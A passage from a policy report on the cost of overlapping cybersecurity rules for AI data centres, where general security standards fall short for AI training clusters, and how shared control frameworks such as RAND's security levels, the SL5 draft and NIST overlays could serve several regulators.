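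The estimate also looks high. Frontier cites a European Commission finding that companies spent an average of 0.52% of turnover on IT security in 2020, so an extra 0.31% would be an increase of about 60%. According to the OECD, the Commission expected NIS2 to raise such spending by up to 22% in newly covered sectors and 12% in the others. A German estimate, reported by the business site MyBusinessFuture, puts the one-off cost at €2.2 billion for 29,500 companies, or about €75,000 each. Frontier's total, divided among the 160,000 companies that the OECD expects NIS2 to affect, is €195,000 per company per year. These estimates cover different periods and kinds of company, so none disproves the others, but they show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

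Other groups have since used Frontier's figure in ways it does not support. In *The Download* (2024), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE combines it with Commission data to say that NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act will cost industry €60.2 billion. Under the heading "Hiring lawyers, not cyber experts", it argues that the money should go towards training and hiring security specialists, but much of Frontier's estimate is the cost of hiring them. Frontier's own summary adds to the confusion by also giving €31.2 billion as the loss in EU economic output from discriminatory trade measures, which is a different quantity.

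Frontier Economics has made similar estimates for single countries. Its *Implications of new cyber security measures in Portugal* (2024) puts the cost there at €529 million. Frontier also studied Poland for the Polish-Chinese General Chamber of Commerce, work it describes in *Balancing cybersecurity measures with economic costs*. These studies apply the same approach for clients with a similar interest, so they do little to confirm the original figure.

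For an AI data centre, the largest cost of divergent rules may be idle equipment, which may not appear in any of this research. If separating customers whose rules conflict left 2% of a €1 billion cluster idle, the operator would have €20 million of equipment earning nothing, far more than it would probably spend on extra audits. A survey about staff time and security budgets would not measure this loss.

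### A model of repeated assessments

A simple calculation shows what operators could save on duplicate assessments. Suppose an operator falls under n sets of rules, an assessment under one of them costs a, and a share o of the requirements is common to all. If every regulator insists on a complete assessment of its own, the total cost is:

n × a

With a shared core, the operator pays for one complete assessment. Each of the other n − 1 regulators then checks only what is specific to its own rules, which costs (1 − o)a. The total becomes:

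a + (n − 1)(1 − o)a

If an operator faces five sets of rules that have 70% of their requirements in common, and each assessment costs €400,000, five separate assessments cost €2 million. Assessing the common requirements only once reduces the total to €880,000, a saving of 56%. These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured them for an AI data centre. The table keeps the cost per assessment at €400,000 and varies the number of sets of rules and the percentage of requirements in common.

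| Sets of rules | Separate assessments | Shared core, 40% in common | Shared core, 70% in common | Shared core, 90% in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €800,000 | €640,000 | €520,000 | €440,000 |
| 5 | €2,000,000 | €1,360,000 | €880,000 | €560,000 |
| 10 | €4,000,000 | €2,560,000 | €1,480,000 | €760,000 |

Estimates of the overlap, o, are likely to be too high. They usually come from comparing the wording of the rules, but two rules that both require encryption may still require different evidence. One assessor might ask for a year of logs and another for a live test. The requirements that differ may also be the expensive ones, such as checking the citizenship of maintenance staff. If the true overlap in the example were 40%, the saving would fall from €1.12 million to €640,000.

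The model probably also overstates the saving because operators already reuse documents, so a fifth assessment is likely to cost less than the first even without any agreement between regulators. It also assumes that regulators accept one another's findings, which GAO's panellists in 2025 named as the part of harmonisation with the least progress. On the other hand, the model leaves out the cost of delay and idle equipment.

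The formula can also be used to check a claim by the Internet Security Alliance (ISA, 2025), an industry lobby group, that duplicate compliance regimes waste between 40% and 78% of resources, depending on the sector. With five sets of rules, a shared core could save 78% only if almost 98% of the requirements were the same. Even with 13 sets, the highest number that any of GAO's panellists mentioned in 2025, the overlap would have to be about 85%. The 40% figure is easier to believe, since five sets of rules with half their requirements in common would produce it.

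ISA adds that nobody has documented any security benefit from the overlapping mandates, but this may be due more to poor data than to the rules themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* finds that the US lacks reliable measures of whether cybersecurity is improving and which policies help, so it would be just as hard to show that the mandates had failed.

AI could reduce the cost of duplication without any change in the law. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) argue that software can do much of the repetitive compliance work, so harmonisation matters less than it ever has. In the model, this would lower the assessment cost, *a*. If AI halved the cost of every assessment, a shared core would save the operator in the example €560,000 instead of €1.12 million.

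Their argument is convincing for forms and questionnaires, where the operator already has the answers and needs to reformat them. It applies less to site visits and simulated attacks. AI also can't settle a real conflict, such as a bank's right to inspect systems that a developer wants to keep closed. And if each regulator still receives different information, cheaper reports won't help any of them see more fully who depends on the operator.

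### Costs for customers

Operators can recover some of these costs through higher prices. Frontier assumes that companies pass on 75%, which in the example would add €840,000 of the €1.12 million duplication cost to customers' bills. This is a general assumption, and Frontier notes that the share depends on competition and on whether costs rise with output. Assessment costs mostly don't rise with each hour of computing sold, so the true share could be lower. Even at 75%, the effect on prices would be small at a large operator, since €840,000 is less than 0.1% of €1 billion in revenue.

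Customers probably lose more through checking suppliers. In ENISA's survey, 55% of organisations said they relied on suppliers' credentials and certificates, and 49% had strict security criteria for purchases. A certificate saves time only if the customer's regulator accepts it. Otherwise the customer has to send the operator its own questions. If 50 customers each sent a questionnaire that took 40 hours to answer, the operator would need more than one full-time employee to reply, and each customer would need someone to read the answers.

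Drougkas and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 370 organisations by the research firm Gartner, in which 76% had increased the time they spent on suppliers' cyber risks since 2021. Even so, nearly 45% reported more disruption from incidents at suppliers. The extra work may have prevented worse disruption, but it did not solve the problem.

Checks also delay new contracts, but none of these surveys measures how long a bank or hospital takes to approve a compute operator. Because of the delay, customers probably stay with suppliers they have already approved. If a hospital needs six months to vet a new operator but can add an AI service from its existing cloud provider in a week, it has a strong reason to choose the existing provider, even at a higher price. If many hospitals do the same, more of them will depend on the same few companies. Fragmented rules could therefore add to systemic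 risk as well as hide it from regulators, though nobody has shown by how much.

Some customers may also lose access to services. The OECD reports that some companies, most often smaller ones, limit their presence in markets with burdensome rules or leave them. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a blog post by law student Aryan Sharma, makes the same argument about AI companies and adds that laws requiring data to stay in a country multiply the cost, because each local site needs its own compliance work. The argument is plausible, but he offers no data on how many companies have withdrawn. The OECD also reports that some companies instead move their data hosting to countries with looser rules and serve customers elsewhere from there.

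### Small operators and the companies that gain

Compliance has a minimum cost, however small the company. Suppose the operator in the model has €20 million in annual turnover. Five separate assessments would cost 10% of that turnover, and assessments with a shared core would still cost 4.4%. For a cloud company with €20 billion in turnover, the same five assessments would cost 0.01%. Its assessments would be more complicated, but even at ten times the price they would cost only 0.1%.

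In ENISA's survey, small and medium-sized organisations spent a larger share of their IT budgets on security than large ones did, which ENISA attributes to basic investments that every organisation needs. About 34% of the small and medium-sized organisations said they could not get the extra money for NIS2, and 59% struggled to find staff in every area of cybersecurity, compared with 32% of all organisations.

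Large companies face more rules because they work in more countries and sectors. GAO's panellists pointed out that these companies often have to follow foreign regulations as well as American ones. A small operator with one site and a few local customers might deal with only two sets of rules, so it would save little from a shared core. The disadvantage is greatest for a small operator that wants to grow, since it has to pay to comply with each new set of rules before it has any customers in that market. In its response to ONCD, a defence industry association called inconsistent rules a barrier to entry for small and mid-sized businesses.

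A large cloud company can therefore benefit from complex regulation even though complying costs it money. If duplicate audits cost it €20 million a year but discourage smaller rivals from bidding for banks' business, it may gain more than it spends. None of these studies tests whether this happens. Some large companies, including Microsoft, have supported calls for more consistent rules, but a company that dislikes the expense may still benefit if its rivals find it harder to comply.

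Auditors, consultants and sellers of security products have a more direct interest. MyBusinessFuture presents Germany's €2.2 billion in NIS2 costs as income for German security providers. This must be an exaggeration, since companies will spend part of the money on their own staff, but suppliers will certainly receive some of it. Much of that income would continue under harmonised rules, because operators would still have to buy the protection. Firms that charge for reassessing the same controls have the most to lose from a shared core.

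## Where existing security standards fail to fit AI data centres

Replacing several assessments with one saves operators money, but it helps regulators only if the assessor checks for the relevant risks. The most widely used security standards were written for office networks and ordinary data centres, so an operator can meet them and still leave its customers' model weights easy to steal.

### The main analyses and their scope

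*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares general security standards with the design of a training cluster to find where the standards' assumptions about networks and monitoring fail. It covers ISO 27001, several NIST publications, the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and SOC 2, a type of audit report that many cloud companies give their customers. It finds that the standards work well in the settings they were written for and that many of their requirements still apply, but that none was designed for AI training. The study considers only data centres with a single owner and no outside customers, so it leaves out the risks of shared machines.

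NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, covers shared facilities. Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had a threat analysis and a set of controls. They examined the hardware, software, storage and workflows, and identified the threats that arise where the two differ. One important difference is that many AI data centres are exposed to the outside, because they answer requests from the public and constantly exchange data with external systems.

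The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate project, although it briefly describes threats from insiders and tampered hardware. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July lists a talk on a wider standards framework and discussions of facilities and suppliers. Until that work is finished, an operator could follow all of the draft's recommendations and still employ unvetted technicians. The Foundation for American Innovation says that current standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks, except at classified sites.

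SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies. The comment period on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and by early December NIST did not appear to have published a final version or the comments. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST guidance became mandatory through federal contracts and FedRAMP. It also finds that the draft's security measures emphasise operators' duties more than those of customers or model owners.

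With input from its 21 experts, IAPS looked for neglected types of attack, giving priority to those that are specific to AI hardware, require state-level skills, or can only be defended against by several suppliers together. It concluded that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson also found a lack of established ones. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), which drew on more than 100 sources and five expert interviews, found that governments had mostly treated AI data centres as ordinary ones.

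All four studies rest on expert judgement and published research rather than measured breaches, so they cannot show how many thefts a new control would prevent. IAPS chose attacks partly because others had neglected them, so its list is not a ranking of the most likely attacks. The studies probably also rely on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be.

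### Traffic too heavy to inspect

In an ordinary data centre, operators place firewalls at the edge of the network and between its internal sections. During AI training, most of the traffic flows between accelerators inside the cluster. They repeatedly combine their results so that they all work on the same version of the model, and a delay in one connection can hold up the rest. The network cards also let one machine read or write another's memory directly, largely bypassing the operating system, so security software that runs on the operating system inspects little of this traffic.

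A requirement to inspect traffic at internal boundaries is hard to meet as written in a large AI cluster. If a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with a connection of 400 gigabits per second, their combined capacity is 4 million gigabits per second. If one firewall could inspect 1,000 gigabits per second, the operator would need 4,000 of them to check everything at full load, and the extra delay would slow training. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the necessary inspection points "simply don't exist" in these networks.

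Operators instead rely on network settings that control which machines can see one another. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis tested clusters from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and from larger providers. On one cluster, the operator had left a default setting active, so the testers could see 532 machine names and other endpoints, including those of other customers. An auditor who checked only the firewalls would have missed this problem. The testers went no further, so the test does not show whether they could also have read the customers' data.

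### Firmware and hidden computers

Many routine security measures, such as malware scans and login records, work through the operating system. The management controllers and firmware sit below it, so an intruder there can avoid those measures. The damage can also spread, because the same management systems control the whole cluster. On one cluster Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave full access to every machine.

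Some network cards are small computers with their own processor, memory and operating system. Operators use them to keep customers apart. By default, Nvidia's version trusts the administrator of the server it is installed in. When a customer rents a whole server, that administrator is often the customer the card is meant to contain. Wiping the server's disk does not clean the card, so any tampering could remain when the next customer arrives. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this weakness and found at least one affected machine.

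Security standards often include supplier vetting. Vetting is harder for accelerators and their network equipment because only a few companies make them, which leaves buyers little bargaining power when they ask to inspect firmware. IAPS also warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. An operator that monitored only its servers would not detect this tampering.

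### Checkpoints and uncleared memory

Hardware fails so often in a large cluster that developers regularly save the state of a training run. Each of these checkpoints contains all the model's weights at that moment, so it is also a portable copy of the model. If a developer saved one every hour for 60 days and deleted none, it would have 1,440 copies to protect. The last few would be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

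General advice on backups aims mainly to prevent loss, so it recommends keeping several copies in different places, where staff can reach them quickly in an emergency, whereas protecting against theft calls for few copies and few people with access. Checkpoints also need protection against tampering, because if a training run restarts from one that an intruder has altered, the alteration could carry over into the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards do not cover these needs well enough.

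Guo and Tomlinson describe a way to recover from some faults by recalculating only the lost part of a training step. The method is meant to save time, but it might also let developers keep fewer checkpoints.

When customers share accelerators, data that one customer leaves in memory could leak to another. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, requires organisations to prevent information from leaking through shared resources, but it does not explain how to clear an accelerator's memory or test that the clearing worked. An assessor could check that the operator erases its disks and never look at the accelerators. Adding instructions for AI hardware to an existing rule should be easier than creating a new rule.

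### Training across several sites

Developers sometimes spread a training run over several data centres because one site cannot supply enough power or cooling. If assessors certify each building separately, every site can pass while nobody examines the connections between them. These connections may carry model updates or whole checkpoints, and any encryption has to be fast enough not to delay training.

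Guo and Tomlinson warn that linking sites can expose internal networks to public infrastructure. Microsoft reduces this exposure by using dedicated fibre-optic cables between some of its sites, but the cables still run far beyond the guards and fences. Linked sites may also belong to different operators or lie in different countries, so two regulators could each hold a satisfactory report on one site without either having assessed the whole system.

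### Incidents without agreed names

The Foundation for American Innovation calls for common terms to describe events such as the theft of model weights, tampering with checkpoints and the sabotage of a training run. Without them, one operator might record a stolen checkpoint as an unauthorised file transfer and another as a storage incident. A regulator with both records could not easily tell that they described the same kind of event. A shared reporting form would not solve this if the operators' staff had already classified the incidents differently.

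AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add to the difficulty. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that federal incident definitions do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Because nobody has broken in, staff looking for an intruder may not treat the event as a security incident.

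NIST has begun work on this. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating its general incident response guidelines as future work. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, open for comment until 18 December. The draft is meant to provide a common language, but it focuses on attacks on AI agents, so it may not help an operator classify the theft of a checkpoint through the management plane. The basic vocabulary is also still changing, since both documents call AI "super intelligence".

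### Audits of systems that keep changing

Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits record a system's state at one moment, whereas AI systems change continuously. Developers update their models, data moves between storage systems, and operators reassign machines to new customers. Suppose an auditor confirms on 1 March that all the firmware is current. On 10 March the manufacturer publishes a fix for a serious flaw, and on 15 March the operator hands some of the servers to a new customer without installing the fix. The certificate is still valid, even though those servers are running firmware with a known flaw.

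Some audits cover more than a single point in time. A "Type II" SOC 2 report covers how well controls worked over a period, usually several months, though the auditor normally checks samples. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* call for independent assessments at least once a year, which still leaves a long time between assessments for things to change.

Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep automated logs of every point at which a dataset is stored, moved or used, from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof concerns AI systems in general, so it does not show how often an operator should check its firmware or management network.

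Continuous monitoring has drawbacks. Guo and Tomlinson recognise that logging must not slow the computing down, and the logs can be sensitive. Nanos and colleagues found that a single access token for one provider's monitoring system could retrieve the logs of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. An operator that collects more evidence for its auditors without protecting it properly could make its customers less safe.

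### Two operators with the same certificate

To obtain an ISO 27001 certificate, an organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks and justifies its choice of controls. For a SOC 2 report, the company describes a system and an auditor examines it against general criteria. This flexibility makes both useful to very different businesses, but it allows certified operators to differ greatly. The table shows two invented examples.

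| Subject | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, staff training and reviews of office accounts | In place | In place |
| Management network | Customers cannot reach it | Some rented servers can reach it |
| Firmware | Checked cryptographically at every start | Updated only when a fault occurs |
| Checkpoints | Encrypted, with few people allowed access | Kept indefinitely on general storage |
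| Accelerator memory | Cleared and tested between customers | Left to default settings |

Both operators could hold an ISO 27001 certificate. Operator B's might cover only its offices and customer website, or the assessor might have accepted a risk assessment that barely considered accelerators. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that such reports cover the environment where models are trained, which suggests that some do not.

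Some operators do much more than a certificate requires. *Building for What's Next*, a promotional article by the cloud company CoreWeave, lists firmware checks and isolated management networks as well as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A regulator who recorded only the certificates would not see the additional protection.

Lee describes another rating, a four-tier industry scale for data centres based on features such as backup power, cooling, cabling and physical security. A top-tier building is less likely to fail, which matters to a hospital that depends on it, but the rating does not measure how easily someone could copy a model through the network.

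The SemiAnalysis tests, which covered 25 providers and 32 clusters between April and July 2026, are the best evidence of how much operators differ. On several clusters, the testers could see information about other customers, and at one provider they gained control of a second account they had set up for the test. In one comparison of software versions, Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks, while a provider in the lowest tier recommended by SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* failed all of them. Azure's results also varied, and in another environment its graphics driver was older than the recommended minimum. Even a sound assessment of one cluster may therefore be a poor guide to another at the same company.

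These tests do not directly show that certified operators failed, because Nanos and colleagues do not report which certificates each provider held. In an earlier rating, SemiAnalysis had placed companies without SOC 2 or ISO 27001 among the underperformers, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, so many of the better-rated providers probably held at least one of these certificates. The sample is also not random, because providers supplied the clusters for a published ranking.

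Most of the weaknesses were also ordinary, such as outdated software and incorrect settings. Existing standards require operators to deal with these, so a new standard for AI data centres would not help much if assessors failed to enforce it.

That finding gives some support to people who doubt that AI needs separate security rules. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that advances in AI do not in themselves require organisations to fundamentally change their approach to cybersecurity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros*. The think tank IFP (2025) proposed adapting strict existing standards, including the top levels of FedRAMP and the defence department's certification programme, and requiring them for the most advanced AI infrastructure.

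The two sides disagree mainly about how much to add to existing standards. The Foundation for American Innovation also wants to start from an existing catalogue and add an overlay, a set of changes for AI clusters. Better enforcement would address outdated software, and clearer instructions would address uncleared memory. The case for new requirements is strongest for checkpoints and uninspected traffic, where following the usual advice can be impractical or even increase the risk of theft.

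The danger for regulators is harmonising too early on existing certificates. Suppose five countries agreed to accept ISO 27001 as sufficient proof of security. Operators would save money on repeated assessments, and companies with no organised approach to security would still fail to qualify. But Operators A and B would look the same in all five countries' records. One of the five regulators might previously have asked Operator B about its firmware, but after the agreement none would have a reason to ask, and Operator B would have less reason to improve.

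## How one set of controls could serve several regulators

If the shared record of an assessment describes each control separately, instead of giving the operator a single pass mark, regulators can still see weak firmware or uncleared memory. A bank supervisor could then read the results on recovery, and an AI regulator could read those on model weights. Several groups have drafted parts of such a framework, but the parts on AI data centres are unfinished, and no regulator appears to accept them as proof of compliance.

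### The parts of a shared framework

The framework would start with a catalogue, a long list of controls that an assessor can check. NIST's SP 800-53 is the obvious candidate because US agencies and many of their suppliers already use it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) described it as having 1,000 controls in 20 "families" and found no equivalent for advanced AI at the time. The catalogue has to suit many kinds of organisation, so it leaves blanks for each to fill in. One control requires an organisation to protect the firmware that starts its equipment, but lets it decide which equipment and how.

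An overlay fills in those blanks for one kind of system. For an AI data centre, it could name the accelerators and management controllers, require a digital signature on their firmware, and add instructions on checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's "high-impact" baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for the most sensitive systems, and documenting where AI networks need a substitute for the usual measure.

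Security levels then determine how many of these controls a facility needs, depending on the attackers it has to withstand. An assessor tests the controls once and records the date, the method, the machines tested and the result. Finally, a crosswalk shows which clause of each law the evidence addresses and what the operator still has to prove separately.

For example, one assessor could test the backups by restoring the data and recording how long it takes, and each regulator could compare that time with its own limit.

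An overlay is binding only if a law or contract requires its use. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal baselines for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI data centres, and an overlay could supply them.

### RAND's five security levels

Few operators need to defend every cluster against a foreign intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels, each of which should stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

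| Level | Attacker | Examples | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Individual hackers, and capable groups making only a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
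| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Operations that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

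RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A defence is generally first required at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly carry out the attack. Eight attacks were probably feasible only for state agencies, so an operator aiming for security level 3 (SL3) does not need specific defences against them.

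The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A regulator can therefore place more confidence in a well-tested SL2 than in a claim of SL4. RAND describes its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so someone would still have to write the tests.

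The levels incorporate some existing rules. SL3 includes the NIST catalogue that US defence contractors must follow, and SL4 includes the FedRAMP High requirements. An operator that reached SL4 would therefore have much of the evidence that a federal agency wants.

The levels cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage or loss of service. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. For example, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to investigate a critical fault, so a hospital that relied on the system might be without it for longer. A high level is little indication of how well a data centre would keep its customers running. Regulators concerned with systemic risk would need a second scale for this, based on measures such as recovery time.

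### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force has begun turning the highest level into checkable controls. Its participants include AI developers, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary draft with 43 controls in 10 families, written as an overlay on SP 800-53. Eleven concern systems and communications, and nine concern the supply chain.

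The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, new chip features and staff vetting. The aim is to let AI developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Most controls from existing high-security standards would also apply, but the task force has left the detailed mapping to later versions.

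In this design, researchers work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief could not copy the weights quickly even after defeating every other defence.

The draft does not set the limit, but a calculation shows how it would work. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of model weights over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection in about 40 seconds. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days, although the connection could still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second. The method fails if the enclave has to send out as much data as the weights contain.

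This protection requires each enclave to fit within one building, and staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. They ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections could be secure enough to remove the restriction.

Operators also can't meet the standard alone, because it requires accelerators that can block the host computer's access to their memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection. Buyers have to ask for such features before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip.

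For regulators, the weakest part of the draft is who checks compliance. The operator's own security chief or site manager approves the building, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. They also have not settled how to vet foreign citizens or staff in overseas offices. A German regulator could hardly rely on the result until both questions were answered.

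### A data centre designed for a single purpose

RAND has since taken a different approach to the same level in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which proposes facilities that only run finished models. The design divides the data centre into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the design meets its specification.

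A March presentation by Comer and Young (2026), *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, shows the kind of compromises involved. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young removed unnecessary features from a generic data centre until they thought they could defend it against a state. It had fixed software, no networking, purpose-built equipment and few on-site staff, and its users had to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility "has limited upside".

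In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, but the August report finds that operators could build these facilities now with proven technology. The conclusions probably differ mostly because the earlier report considered models that serve customers over the internet, whereas the new facilities would limit connectivity and physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so there are no test results yet.

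A bank could not use a data centre that responds intermittently to detect payment fraud. For most customers, the useful parts of this work are individual components, such as one-way links and proven designs, which an operator could use in a more ordinary facility.

### Broader standards and their legal standing

NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI. The series began as COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) and became COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. None is specifically for data centre operators, although the overlays will cover components such as model weights.

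So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay. According to the outline (NIST, 2026), its staff match known attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53, assume the organisation already has the "moderate" baseline, and adapt the remaining controls to the use case. Organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a regulator that wanted to rely on an overlay would first have to set a minimum selection.

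The proposals also have different starting points. NIST's outline builds on the moderate baseline, the Foundation for American Innovation prefers the high one, and the SL5 draft will build on a defence department standard for classified information. So two operators could both truthfully claim to follow an AI overlay on SP 800-53 but have very different levels of protection.

The Cyber AI Profile is less detailed. It adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve and leaves the choice of controls open. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers protecting AI systems and using AI in cyber defence. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, with links to more standards. The profile is voluntary, but KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators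 may come to use it as a benchmark. The profile could give a bank's board and its supervisor common terms, but an assessor could not use it to test a server.

The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025, with 243 controls in 18 areas. Because the matrix covers the whole chain from cloud providers to companies that use AI, it suits shared data centres better than NIST's planned overlays. Operators can use it to answer customers' questions, but meeting its controls does not by itself satisfy any of the laws described earlier.

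International standards have the strongest legal standing, though they are less specific. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, as ISO 27001 does for information security. In Europe, the EN 50600 series covers data centre buildings, power and cooling, and a 2025 specification from the standards body ETSI covers the security of AI models and systems. Even together, these standards contain little guidance on how to test an accelerator's firmware.

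Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard the Commission has endorsed for a particular duty is presumed to comply with that duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice until such a standard exists.

| Framework | What it covers | Status | Acceptance by regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Theft of model weights | Published in 2024 | None; RAND did not write them for compliance |
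| SL5 standard | Long-term preparations against the most capable states | Preliminary draft | None apparent |
| RAND's inference data centres | Facilities that run finished models | Design strategy; no prototype yet | None apparent |
| COSIS, formerly COSAiS | Use and development of AI | Concept paper and one outline | None; voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes for organisations that use AI | Preliminary draft | None apparent; voluntary |
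| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud, model and application providers | Finished | Not sufficient alone under the laws described earlier |
| ISO 27001 | Management of information security | Finished | Belgium accepts it under NIS2; partial evidence under DORA |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Finished | No automatic proof of compliance with the AI Act |
| EN 50600 | Data centre buildings and utilities | Finished | Not sufficient alone for cybersecurity duties |

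The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has published its own framework for examining banks' use of AI without waiting for these projects. The framework has its own example risk tiers and sections on cybersecurity and suppliers. It suits bank examiners, but an operator with bank customers may now face questions based on another set of categories.

### One control in full: firmware on management controllers

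Firmware on the management controllers, one of the weak points that existing audits can miss, makes a useful test case. SP 800-53 has a control for protecting the firmware that starts a machine, numbered SI-7(10), with blanks for the components and the methods. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the first blank with AI accelerators and the second with signature checks and protected storage. They leave start-up checks on other components to existing US rules for national security systems, so a common overlay would have to add the management controllers. The requirement could read:

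*Each management controller runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed and the operator has approved. The controller checks the firmware before every update and at every start, and rejects anything else, even if an administrator requests it.*

The assessor could test this in four steps:

1. List every management controller in the cluster, with its model and firmware version, and compare the list with the machines actually present.
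2. Choose controllers at random and try to install altered firmware from an account with full administrator rights. Each attempt should fail.
3. Try to install an old version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. This should also fail, because the operator no longer approves it.
4. Restart the controllers and ask each for an attestation, a signed statement of the firmware it has loaded. Compare the answers with the approved list.

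If 1% of the controllers in a large cluster would accept altered firmware, an assessor who tested 20 at random would have only an 18% chance of finding one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 tests. The fourth step can cover every machine automatically, but it shows only what firmware each controller has loaded, not what it would accept from an intruder.

The evidence would be dated records of the machines, failed installation attempts, attestations and any exceptions. Checking attestations takes some skill. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had trouble validating them in a survey for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. Regulators would probably need common software to check attestations, or they might reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

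The crosswalk below matches the evidence to five sets of rules.

| Rules | Closest provision | What the evidence shows | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal systems | SI-7(15) in NIST's high baseline | The controller checks signatures before installing firmware | The other controls in the baseline |
| NIS2 | Point 6.6 in the annex to the 2024 regulation for cloud and data centre providers | Updates come from trusted sources and pass an integrity check | Prompt installation, and testing of updates before use |
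| DORA | Articles 10 and 11 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | The controllers accept only authorised software | Deadlines for updates, regular checks of settings and the bank's right to audit |
| HIPAA | Section 164.312(c) of the Security Rule | One safeguard against improper changes to patient records | The operator's own risk analysis and its other safeguards |
| China's multi-level scheme | "Trusted verification" at level 3 | The controller verifies its firmware at start-up | Use of approved cryptographic products, and a test by a licensed Chinese assessor |

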